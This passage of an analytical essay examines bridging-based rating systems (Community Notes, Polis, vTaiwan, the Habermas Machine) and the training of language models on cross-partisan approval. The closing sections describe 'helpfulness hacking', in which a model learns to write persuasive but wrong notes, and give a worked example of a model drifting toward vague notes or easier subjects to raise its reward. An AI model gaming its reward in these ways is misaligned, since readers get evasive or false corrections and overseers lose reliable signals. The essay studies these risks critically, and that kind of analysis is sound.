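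Suppose, as an extreme case, that each camp rejects every statement that helps the other. An agreement rule applied to these statements would block all 83 partisan falsehoods, but also 78 truths that help the left and 12 that help the right. Only statements that help neither side could pass, and more of those are false (37) than true (30). The accepted statements would look politically balanced, even though most of the partisan truths helped the left. Two equally biased camps would be enough to produce this result, because each blocked truth is unwelcome to one camp, as in the earlier case, and most of them are unwelcome to the right.

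Differences in what people share suggest the same conclusion. In October 2020, researchers collected Twitter accounts that had used US election hashtags and sampled 9,000, half of which had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group. Mosleh (2024) reports these figures in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, a summary of a study he wrote with four colleagues.

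The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers got this result using eight fact-checkers' trust ratings of 60 sites, and again using ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. A rule against sharing unreliable news, applied neutrally, would therefore have penalised the Trump group more often, even without the bias that many conservatives saw as the obvious explanation.

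The study shows that unequal suspensions are not enough to establish that Twitter was biased, but Mosleh and his colleagues say their data can't rule bias out. The sample also covers only politically active users at one moment, so it doesn't represent conservatives and liberals in general.

Republican and Democratic politicians also differ in how often they link to unreliable sites. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* used one database of such sites and found that the share of Republican politicians' links leading to them rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share was below 1% in both periods. This matters for ordinary users because those who follow politicians and other public figures with worse PolitiFact records tend to share lower-quality news themselves. Mosleh and Rand found in *Measuring exposure to misinformation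 from political elites on Twitter* that this association held after they adjusted for users' estimated ideology.

### Does the choice of test items create the gap?

A researcher can make either party look gullible by choosing which questions to ask. Garrett and Bond raise this problem with earlier studies, which often asked about climate change, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq or Barack Obama's birthplace. Prominent Republicans had made misleading statements about all three. A quiz made up of falsehoods popular on the left might have produced the opposite result.

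Choosing stories by engagement removes much of the researchers' discretion, but most of the engagement came from Facebook, so its ranking software influenced which stories qualified. The researchers then kept only stories whose main claims were clearly true or clearly false, judging this partly by fact-checkers' verdicts, and wrote the statements themselves. A critic who distrusts fact-checkers could object to each of these steps.

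Critics could also say that true stories favoured the left because the mainstream press prefers to report news that favours the left. Garrett and Bond reply that a liberal press would not explain why the falsehoods favoured the right. They suspect that foreign propaganda and falsehoods from Donald Trump, then president, contributed to the pattern. If so, it might weaken or reverse under a Democratic president, but they couldn't test this because their study covered six months in 2019.

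Some researchers avoid the problem by giving people equal numbers of true and false items that favour each side. This tests more fairly whether one party is more biased, but it removes the imbalance that people face in practice. That imbalance matters more for a platform, because its raters have to judge the posts people actually write.

Studies of shared links usually rate the publisher rather than the individual claim, and they miss most posts, which contain no link. Ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople address the concern that fact-checkers are partisan, but they do not solve either of these problems.

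### Community Notes does not force equal outcomes

The main reply to the charge of false balance is that bridging treats raters evenly, not posts. The equation has no term for the post author's party and sets no quota for corrections. If raters on both sides find more errors in one party's posts, those posts will get more notes.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that labelled a post misleading. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts that person followed and, where needed, from a language model's analysis of the person's posts.

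| | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Number of notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

The overall ratio of 2.3 is the product of the other two. Contributors wrote 50% more notes on Republicans' posts than on Democrats', and those notes were about 50% more likely to win agreement. The difference in agreement rates remained after the researchers adjusted for subject, number of followers and similar features of the accounts. Two simpler ways of inferring party gave overall ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

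The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 81.9% of the posts with a helpful note, and narrowest on the economy, where they had written 63.7%. People from different parties can therefore agree even on subjects where one side is wrong more often.

Republicans' posts accounted for 60% of proposed Community Notes and 70% of those rated helpful. Posting volume does not explain this, because Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, even after Musk bought the company. Community Notes may have too many left-leaning contributors, which could produce a surplus of proposed notes on Republicans' posts, but bridging should then have made the Republican share smaller among helpful notes than among proposed ones.

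Partisan bias among fact-checkers can't easily explain the whole asymmetry in the study, because professional fact-checkers didn't vote on the notes. Raters on the right also presumably supported many of the helpful notes even though these corrected posts from their own side, and that kind of approval is the strongest evidence.

But the result is weaker evidence that the notes were accurate. Renault and colleagues use a helpful rating as a proxy for a misleading post. This assumes that agreement tracks accuracy, so their result can't confirm that it does. Notes on Republicans' posts might be rated helpful more often partly because those notes are better written or address easier targets. Adjusting for broad subjects would not remove such differences.

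### The notes that never won agreement

About 91% of the notes in the study never reached helpful status. Subtracting the helpful notes from the totals leaves about 117,500 on Republicans' posts and 81,300 on Democrats' posts. Nobody checked how many of these were accurate, and the answer could completely change what we conclude from the study.

Suppose that every helpful note was accurate, and so were 30% of the other notes on Republicans' posts and 10% of those on Democrats' posts. Accurate corrections of Republicans would then outnumber those of Democrats by about 3.5 to 1, and the published ratio of 2.3 would understate the difference. If the two percentages were swapped, the ratio would be about 0.8 to 1, with slightly more accurate corrections of Democrats than of Republicans. These percentages are invented, but either set fits the published totals.

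Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and 13 were rated helpful. Renault and colleagues cite this as a case where a proposed note doesn't necessarily mean the post is misleading, because prominent politicians attract notes from their opponents. Many of the other 998 notes probably came from opponents and targeted posts that weren't misleading. But some may have been accurate corrections that Democratic raters refused to endorse, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

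The finding therefore answers only one version of the false-balance objection. Bridging does not make the parties look equally truthful, but it can still leave a settled question unanswered when one side dislikes the answer. The unequal totals among published notes do not show how often that happens. To measure it, researchers would need to have experts grade a random sample of unpublished notes on both parties' posts, ideally about subjects such as climate and vaccines, where the reference standard is strongest.

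## Is bridging better suited to value judgements than to facts?

An agreement rule can leave a true correction unpublished when one camp dislikes a settled fact. This is a failure because the fact holds whether or not anyone accepts it. By contrast, if most people on both sides came to accept an answer to whether 16-year-olds should have the vote, that would be a reason to adopt it, even if it didn't prove the answer was the best one.

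Bridging is better suited to value judgements than to facts. Agreement on a factual claim is at most evidence of its truth, which doesn't depend on whether people agree. When a group chooses among values, broad acceptance can help make the outcome legitimate, giving the people who have to live with it reason to treat it as binding. However, agreement on values has problems of its own, and most political claims mix values with facts.

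### What bridging is for

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as more "mutual understanding and trust across divides". The definition doesn't mention truth, and it doesn't require agreement, since people can respond warmly to a post while disputing much of what it says. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that bridging may be too neutral a goal by itself where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding.

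The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of why acceptance across divides matters for values. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that a society whose citizens hold deeply different religious and moral views can be just and stable through an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same basic principles of justice for reasons drawn from its own outlook. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win.

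Miller wants researchers to share standards of evidence because people who agree on a fact for unrelated reasons may have agreed by accident. In an overlapping consensus on values, however, it does not matter if a Catholic and an atheist agree for different reasons.

Bridging is only a rough way to find what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Rawls was mainly concerned with a society's basic principles, not everyday policy, and he asked what citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. A bridged rating measures what raters actually endorse, and it doesn't show whether they do so out of moral conviction or only as a compromise to keep the peace.

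### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of bridging on a policy question is a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about the ride-hailing company Uber. Volunteer programmers had built the consultation platform, vTaiwan, which used Polis. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, but could not reply to each other. Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* reports that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements.

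MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that voting soon split participants into a group in favour of Uber and a group against it, the second about twice as large. Members of both groups then began writing statements the other side could accept, on matters such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements received almost universal approval. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, took them into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules along the same lines.

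Some of the seven statements were specific, such as that drivers should be allowed to work for several fleets. But another was that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime. A taxi driver and an Uber driver could both support that statement while disagreeing about what is fair.

The settlement did not last. By April 2019 Uber was in dispute with the transport ministry again, and one of its executives called for a consultation that would "get everybody at the table", the Taipei Times (2019) reported. In *Service Continues*, Uber complains that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental companies and consumers from work on a later rule change. Uber has an obvious interest in saying so, and a later dispute does not show that the first agreement was bad. The government had no duty to follow vTaiwan's results, and in 2016 a new administration withdrew all pending bills, including one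 on online alcohol sales based on proposals from about 450 vTaiwan participants.

Legitimacy also depends on who takes part. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on regulating AI, held in December 2024, in which 104 people voted online and 44 volunteers attended a workshop. A hundred volunteers might answer a factual question correctly, but they can't accept a policy on behalf of Taiwan's 23 million people.

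### Choices built into the software

The software also influences which statements appear to have broad support. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and the program's code. Polis normally gives priority to statements that people agree with. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected. This rule dates from 2018, so it did not affect the Uber consultation. A bug disabled it from March 2025 to July 2026.

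In these conversations, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. It is unclear how much of this comes from the priority rule, because people may prefer to write statements that others will like.

Polis also always looks for at least two groups, even when opinion varies smoothly. Moats and Tseng point out that a plot of the participants in the Uber consultation shows one broad spectrum, and that the comments were more nuanced than "for" and "against". Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, and in 42 of them the result differed from the number Polis had reported.

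The choice of scoring formula also matters, because each formula reflects a different view of what counts as fair support. Blair and colleagues describe a population split into groups of 70% and 30%, in which 60% of people overall approve of a statement. The Remesh formula, which takes the lower of the two groups' approval rates, gives the highest score when 60% of each group approves. The Polis formula, which multiplies the rates, gives that case 0.36, but gives 0.43 when everyone in the small group and only 43% of the large group approve.

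For factual questions, researchers can test which formula selects more accurate statements. Value judgements have no comparable standard to test against, so a platform has to defend its formula as a fair procedure.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis relies on participants to write statements that both sides can accept, whereas the Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, generates them. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

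Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI system for writing group statements with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Each member of a small group, usually of five, wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose a winner from the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it in response.

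Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who were trained and could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms professional mediators.

Deliberation also changed people's opinions and raised agreement within groups by about eight points on average. Agreement here is the larger side's share minus the smaller side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the rise.

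The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so they had more than proportional influence on the text after the criticism round. But participants' own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

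Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers left out the stage in which members normally hear from experts, and the system that wrote the group statements can't check facts. They acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed group statement.

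A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of information, and suggests giving participants vetted evidence. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise describes the system as a way to find common ground among people who are already informed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the system can broaden agreement, but they don't show whether the people who came to support a higher minimum wage had a realistic idea of its effects.

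### Could agreement on values also be evidence?

The contrast between facts and values is less sharp for moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If "slavery is wrong" is such a claim, agreement between opposed camps could be evidence for it in the same way as for a factual claim.

Nobody can measure how strong that evidence is, because any panel of moral experts would be as controversial as the claims it judged. Shared errors are also a serious concern. Ovadya and Thorburn note that some people on the left and the right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and that this prejudice bridges the political divide. In the 1840s, both main US parties had members who defended slavery.

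A moral realist can still accept the argument from legitimacy, since being right about a moral question doesn't automatically give someone the authority to impose the answer on others. For a realist, cross-partisan agreement can make a policy more legitimate even if the policy is wrong. People who deny that there are moral truths can value agreement solely for the legitimacy it gives a policy. On both views, agreement can help legitimize choices about values, a role it doesn't have in questions of fact.

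### Bland answers and outvoted minorities

Critics say bridging favours positions that offend nobody. A debate on Join, a Taiwanese government platform that also uses Polis, illustrates the concern. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to make caning a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. Some supported caning, some opposed it, and others thought it too lenient. The statements that won broad support were about preventing these crimes, for instance with alcohol locks in cars, and not about caning.

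MIT Technology Review suggests that people had realised they were asking the wrong question. That may be true, and alcohol locks could do more good than a decision on caning. But the participants may have left the hard question unanswered, which would leave the existing law in force. Rules that require broad agreement favour the status quo in this way, even when it lacks broad support.

The 2026 follow-up on the Habermas Machine warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

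Ovadya and Thorburn respond to such criticism by saying that bridging should make conflict more productive, not remove it. This is a good defence of the goal, but a weaker one of systems that score statements only by approval. A statement that helps people understand exactly where they disagree may win little approval, and such a system would then rank it low.

Bridging can also fail to protect a minority that is right, depending on which divisions the system takes into account. Suppose that 10% of the people in each party belong to a small religious group, and that a proposal would ban one of its practices. Everyone else approves of the ban. Approval is then 90% in both parties, which gives a note intercept of 0.40 in the simplified model of Community Notes, enough to pass. Remesh would give the ban 0.90 and Polis 0.81 if they compared the two parties. If Polis instead treated the religious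 group as a separate group, the ban would score zero because none of the group's members approve of it.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that protect minorities more reliably, by guaranteeing them some influence in every possible deliberation and letting them avoid the statements they most oppose. The evidence from the Habermas Machine shows only that minorities had influence on average. But a rule that protects minorities according to their size can't ensure that a very small minority prevails when it is right. Societies usually rely on rights that a popular vote can't remove for that.

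### When a fact needs acceptance

Acceptance can matter for facts as well as for value judgements, because a correction does little good if the people who believe the falsehood dismiss it. Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) use this point in *Rescuing Counterspeech* to defend bridging for factual corrections. Suppose group A tends to believe a false post and group B tends to disbelieve it. A reply that only group A likes probably repeats the error, and a reply that only group B likes probably won't change minds in group A. Peng and Grimmelmann conclude that in a polarised setting, a reply can correct misinformation effectively if and only if both groups approve of it.

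This is a good reason to prefer a bridging correction when several accurate ones are available. But "if and only if" is too strong, because a correction that most of group A rejects may still persuade some of its members, or people in neither group. The argument explains why agreement makes a true correction more useful, but not how to establish that the correction is true.

### Ratings that mix facts and values

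Many labels used in moderation combine a factual judgement with a value judgement. Suppose a post correctly says that crime rose by 5% last year, but crime is still half what it was twenty years ago. Whether the post is misleading depends partly on what readers conclude from it, which researchers could find out by asking them. It also depends on whether the post should have mentioned the longer trend, which is a judgement about relevance.

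Peng and Grimmelmann reasonably define misinformation to include posts that are literally true but give readers a false belief unless someone adds context. But every post leaves something out, so deciding that a post is missing context always requires a judgement about which omissions matter. Community Notes uses the word "helpful", which is broader still because it also covers tone and clarity.

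When two camps disagree about whether a note is helpful, they may accept the same facts and disagree about relevance. A platform could reduce this confusion by asking separately whether a note's facts are correct and whether its context matters. It could then check the facts against the evidence and require agreement only on whether the context matters.

### Can people tell facts from opinions?

That plan would depend on someone deciding which statements are factual, and many people find this difficult. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, asked 2,500 Americans in March 2019 to label twelve claims as statements of fact or statements of opinion. They define a statement of fact as one that objective evidence can prove or disprove, so it can be false. On average, people labelled about 60% of the claims correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Nearly half (45.7%) did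 no better than chance.

The hardest claim to classify was that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. It is false, but only 26% recognised it as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people thought the claim was wrong but felt others were entitled to their opinion.

People also made partisan mistakes, tending to classify claims that suited their party as facts and claims that suited the other party as opinions. On a scale from 0 to 100%, where 100% means that every answer favoured the person's own party, the average score was 28.5%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. This partisan bias increased with hostility towards the other party, and the increase was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. Education and political knowledge reduced other mistakes but made little difference to partisan ones.

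The result depends partly on the researchers' own labels. They labelled as factual a claim about the Islamic State that referred to "a significant portion" of territory, but later decided it was borderline. They also chose which claims suited which party. Still, people have similar difficulty with other questions and outside the United States. *That's just, like, your opinion* (Goldberg and Marquart, 2024) found that people in ten European countries had considerable trouble sorting six statements about the European Union into facts and opinions.

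A platform shouldn't let raters decide by vote whether a claim is factual, because partisans could relabel an unwelcome fact as an opinion and then demand that any correction have their agreement.

### Do fact-checkers make value judgements too?

Professional fact-checkers are an obvious alternative to bridging, but some scholars argue that they also mix facts with judgement. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object that fact-checkers give a single verdict to statements that contain several facts, and that they rate predictions. They think these habits rest on the mistaken assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate.

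In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replies that Uscinski and Butler generalised too far from examples drawn from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also reports a study that found fact-checking to be highly consistent. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) answers that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, and that claims about the causes of social and economic events remain open to dispute.

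Uscinski is right that fact-checkers can agree with each other and still be wrong, just as two political camps can. But the possibility of a shared bias isn't evidence that fact-checkers have one. His objection is also much stronger for some claims than for others. Reporting how many votes a candidate received takes very little judgement, while rating the claim that a tax cut caused a fall in unemployment requires a fact-checker to decide what would have happened without the tax cut. The best response is to keep fact-checking but rate the parts of a claim separately.

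### Does raising the minimum wage hurt workers?

The claim that raising the minimum wage hurts workers is partly measurable. Official statistics can show how many people earned less than the new minimum, what happened to their pay, and whether employment rose or fell afterwards.

Another part is empirical but disputed. There is a true number of jobs lost because of the increase, but nobody can observe it directly. Economists have to estimate what employment would have been without the increase, and different methods can give different answers.

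The rest is about values. If some workers gain and others lose, someone has to decide how to weigh the gains against the losses. There is a similar choice in the word "workers", which could mean everyone on low pay, teenagers, or people looking for a job.

A simplified example shows how these parts interact. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers who each earn $24,000 a year, and a higher minimum wage raises this to $30,000 for those who keep their jobs. One group of economists estimates that 2% will lose their jobs, and another estimates 10%. The table shows the net benefit to the workers as a group, depending on how much a dollar lost to unemployment counts relative to a dollar gained in higher pay. All the figures are invented and leave out changes in prices, working hours and benefits.

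| Weight of a lost dollar | If 2% lose their jobs | If 10% lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a dollar gained | +$5.4 million | +$3.0 million |
| 3 times as much | +$4.4 million | −$1.8 million |
| 15 times as much | −$1.3 million | −$30.6 million |

People who count all dollars equally will favour the increase whichever economists are right, and people who weigh a lost dollar 15 times as heavily as a gained one will oppose it either way. The economists' dispute changes the answer only for people in between, such as those who weigh a lost dollar three times as heavily. Two people can therefore accept the same estimate and disagree about whether the increase hurts workers, or accept different estimates and agree.

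Each part of the claim needs a different method:

| Part of the claim | Type of question | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to pay and employment | Measurable fact | Official statistics, which a fact-checker or a well-sourced note can report |
| How many jobs the increase cost | Disputed estimate | A panel of economists that publishes a range and the level of support for each estimate |
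| How to weigh lost jobs against higher pay | Value judgement | Public deliberation followed by a vote, with bridging to find terms that both sides can accept |

Bridging can help a little with the first two parts, for example by identifying an explanation that both camps find clear, but it shouldn't determine the content of that explanation. If nearly all the economists supported one estimate, giving equal space to another to win agreement would create false balance. For the third part, economists can explain what each weighting implies, but their expertise gives them no special authority to choose one.

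If people deliberate before they have seen estimates of a policy's effects, their agreement may rest on a mistake about those effects. The Habermas Machine assembly had this weakness when it discussed the minimum wage.

### Who decides where the facts end?

Dividing a claim in this way gives power to whoever does it. If a platform treats the number of lost jobs as a matter of opinion, either camp can block a well-supported estimate. If it treats the weighting as a technical question, experts make a political choice. It is also easy to miss the factual part of a claim that has been labelled an opinion. Mettler and Mondak classify as opinion the claim that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", as did 69% of their survey respondents. But the claim also implies that the economy would do worse without the increase, which economists can study.

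One way to tell factual questions from value judgements is to ask people on both sides, before they see any results, what evidence would change their minds. If they name the same evidence, the question is empirical, at least for the purposes of their debate. If someone says that no evidence could matter, that person may be making a value judgement or may be protecting a factual belief from being tested, so this answer alone can't rule out that the question is factual.

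An independent editor or panel would have to make the final decision about which claims are factual and which are value judgements, publish that division with its reasons, and let both camps challenge it. This would bring back some of the central authority that platforms hoped to avoid by adopting bridging. But a platform that applies one agreement rule to every claim has also made a choice, because it treats facts and values alike without telling users.

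## What happens when language models are trained or scored on cross-partisan ratings?

An agreement rule applied to finished notes determines which ones readers see. If a developer also trains a language model on the ratings, the rule influences which claims the model addresses and what it writes. Any gap between agreement and accuracy then matters more, because training favours whatever raises the score.

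### Rewarding predicted agreement

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method called reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. Chatbot developers often base this score, called the reward, on which of two answers a small group of people prefers. RLCF would instead draw on ratings from the whole Community Notes community.

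A separate reward model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft. Software would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, the number that determines whether a note is published, and use it as the reward. In the earlier simplified example with two camps, a draft with predicted approval of 90% in one camp and 40% in the other has an expected intercept of 0.15. A rewrite with predicted approval of 80% in both camps has an expected intercept of 0.30. Training would therefore favour the rewrite, even though the first camp is predicted to like it less.

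This reward is a prediction of raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for accuracy. A draft can score well because it is accurate, because raters would approve of it despite its errors, or because the reward model overestimates their approval.

Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, a model could become very good at writing persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Better models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot. They warn that maximising only the predicted score would lead to bland, "optimally inoffensive" notes. They also see a risk that human writers will lose interest and that raters will face more notes than they can handle.

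To counter blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. That could make notes more varied, but not necessarily more accurate. Their suggestion for raters addresses accuracy more directly. One AI program would attack a note's sources and logic, another would defend them, and a person would judge the exchange. People would also still decide which notes appear. This protects readers when the reward model predicts raters' judgments incorrectly, but not when the raters themselves are mistaken.

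### How X's Community Writer works

X now runs a system built on similar ideas, called the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), whose team operates it, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system submits notes through the same public interface as other AI writers, and human raters decide whether to publish them.

The process starts with feeds of posts that X users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether a post is true. A "Notable Post Model" predicts which posts will receive a published note, using each post's content, its engagement and its author's history with Community Notes.

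Two language models then research the selected posts and draft notes, or decline to. One is Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions, and the other, CN Grok, is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say this training uses what people previously found helpful, but they don't specify a reward, so it is unclear how closely the training follows the RLCF proposal. Each model can produce up to three drafts, and another program picks the best one by predicting whether raters will think it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

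Several filters, called rejectors, then check the draft. One is a Grok model trained to predict whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares the draft with the 100 most recent published notes and the 100 most recent notes that raters rejected or the system deleted. A third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources. If a note claims that a video is old, for example, its source must contain the same video.

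After submission, a Deletion Model checks the ratings every 60 seconds and removes notes that seem unlikely to be published. It can remove a note after three ratings if its confidence is high enough. The system may also revise a note that hasn't gained agreement after one or three hours.

The table follows posts from the largest feed through these stages between 2 and 29 June 2026.

| Stage | Posts | Share of the previous stage |
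|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Selected by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 | 65.9% |
| Given a submitted note | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Given a published note | 946 | 10.5% |

Most of the selection therefore happens before any human rater sees a note. Such filtering can be reasonable, because many posts in the feed probably need no correction and others are too obscure to attract enough ratings. But the Notable Post Model also dropped about a quarter of the posts in this feed that had a published human-written note.

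The labels these components learn from are a bigger concern. The Notable Post Model treats a post without a published note as a negative example, regardless of why it has none. The helpfulness filter and the Deletion Model also predict a note's status. If raters deadlock over a true correction, all three can learn to score similar notes as not worth writing, submitting or keeping. Although they predict publication rather than truth, readers could end up seeing much the same thing as if the models had classified the correction as false.

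### What the results measure

Across all its feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. Its published notes received 55% of all views of published notes, while its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. The publication Indicator found that just eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

The system also extends coverage. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors saw the AI note and felt no need to propose an alternative, but some contributors may never have seen the post.

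None of these figures measures factual accuracy. Miller and colleagues evaluate notes by status, speed, views and ratings used, and they count a note as "low quality" if raters reject it or its author deletes it. For accuracy, they cite the *JAMA* study of vaccine notes. Those notes predate the AI writers, so the study can't show how accurate the AI notes are.

The Community Writer includes steps that should improve accuracy, such as web research and the screenshot check. But its stated goal is to maximise published notes, and nobody can tell how well these steps work without independently checking the output.

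Raters have stopped some errors by AI writers. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the false note about the "No Kings" protest in Boston came from an AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle. Other AI notes seemed not to account for Donald Trump's second term as president. Raters approved none of these notes, nor the early AI note that missed the point of the Los Angeles vote rumour. These cases don't show how often AI errors get past raters.

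### What raters like about AI notes

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best evidence on why raters favour AI notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers' AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts for contributors to rate. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They did not train the writer on ratings, but they instructed it to use sources from across the political spectrum. It used Grok for research and an OpenAI model for writing.

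Li and Bakker counted "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. After adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes, they found that AI notes scored 0.098 higher than human notes among raters near the centre of X's line of disagreement. The advantage was 0.095 among raters on the left and only 0.012 among those on the right. In a version that uses each rater's exact position, f, the estimated advantage is:

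advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

Negative values of f represent raters on the left and positive values represent raters on the right. The AI notes' advantage falls to zero at about f = 0.55, and the fitted curve predicts that raters further right prefer the human notes. Estimates at the ends of a fitted curve are less certain, but both versions suggest that the AI notes gained most of their extra approval from the centre and left, which helps less when the right is withholding agreement.

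Despite this advantage, a smaller share of AI notes than human notes was published (13.1% against 18.0%). Timing probably explains part of the gap, because X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. The median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had a higher average intercept (0.21 against 0.18), and the difference in publication rates was not statistically significant.

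Raters' tags help explain the higher scores. The percentages below are averages across posts that had both kinds of note. Raters could choose the first two tags if they rated a note "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the other tags if they rated it "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful".

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
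| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Critics complained less about the AI notes' tone and sources, but called them incorrect about as often (the small difference could easily be due to chance, p = 0.32). They also called the AI notes unnecessary more often, often because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

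The "incorrect" figures don't establish that the two kinds of note contained equally many errors, because they are shares of critical ratings, and AI notes attracted proportionally fewer "not helpful" ratings. If 20% of an AI note's raters and 25% of a human note's raters were critical, about 4.8% of all the AI note's raters would call it incorrect, compared with 5.7% for the human note. Raters can also be wrong when they tag a note as incorrect.

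The tags show that a note's score can rise for reasons other than raters seeing fewer errors. A reward based on these ratings would combine sourcing, tone, relevance and perceived accuracy in one number, so a developer who saw it rise would not know which of them had improved.

### How a model could learn to be vague

Suppose a developer uses such a reward to train a model to write notes on a divisive subject. A plain, true note wins agreement 8% of the time, while a vaguer note, which is also true but avoids the disputed point, wins it 30% of the time. At first, the model writes the plain version in 90% of its drafts. After each round, the developer keeps only the notes that won agreement and trains the model to imitate them.

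The vague version is 3.75 times as likely to win (30 divided by 8), so each round multiplies the odds of a vague draft by 3.75.

| Rounds of training | Plain drafts | Drafts that win agreement | Plain notes among the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 71% |
| 1 | 71% | 14% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 27% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 29% | 1% |

The success rate almost triples and precision stays at 100%, but hardly any of the published notes still answer the question that divides people. If the vague note were subtly false instead, the calculation would be the same, but precision would collapse.

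The model could also learn to avoid the divisive subject. If it can submit only a limited number of notes, and plain notes about scams get agreement half the time, it will get more reward by writing about scams than by writing either version of the divisive note.

X's rules create some of this pressure even for writers that never train on ratings. The number of notes an AI writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its published notes minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all the notes that count. Notes on which raters deadlock count in the total, so they lower the hit rate. Under the formula Miller and colleagues publish, an established writer with a hit rate of 8% can submit 36 notes a day, while one with a hit rate of 20% or more can submit up to 500.

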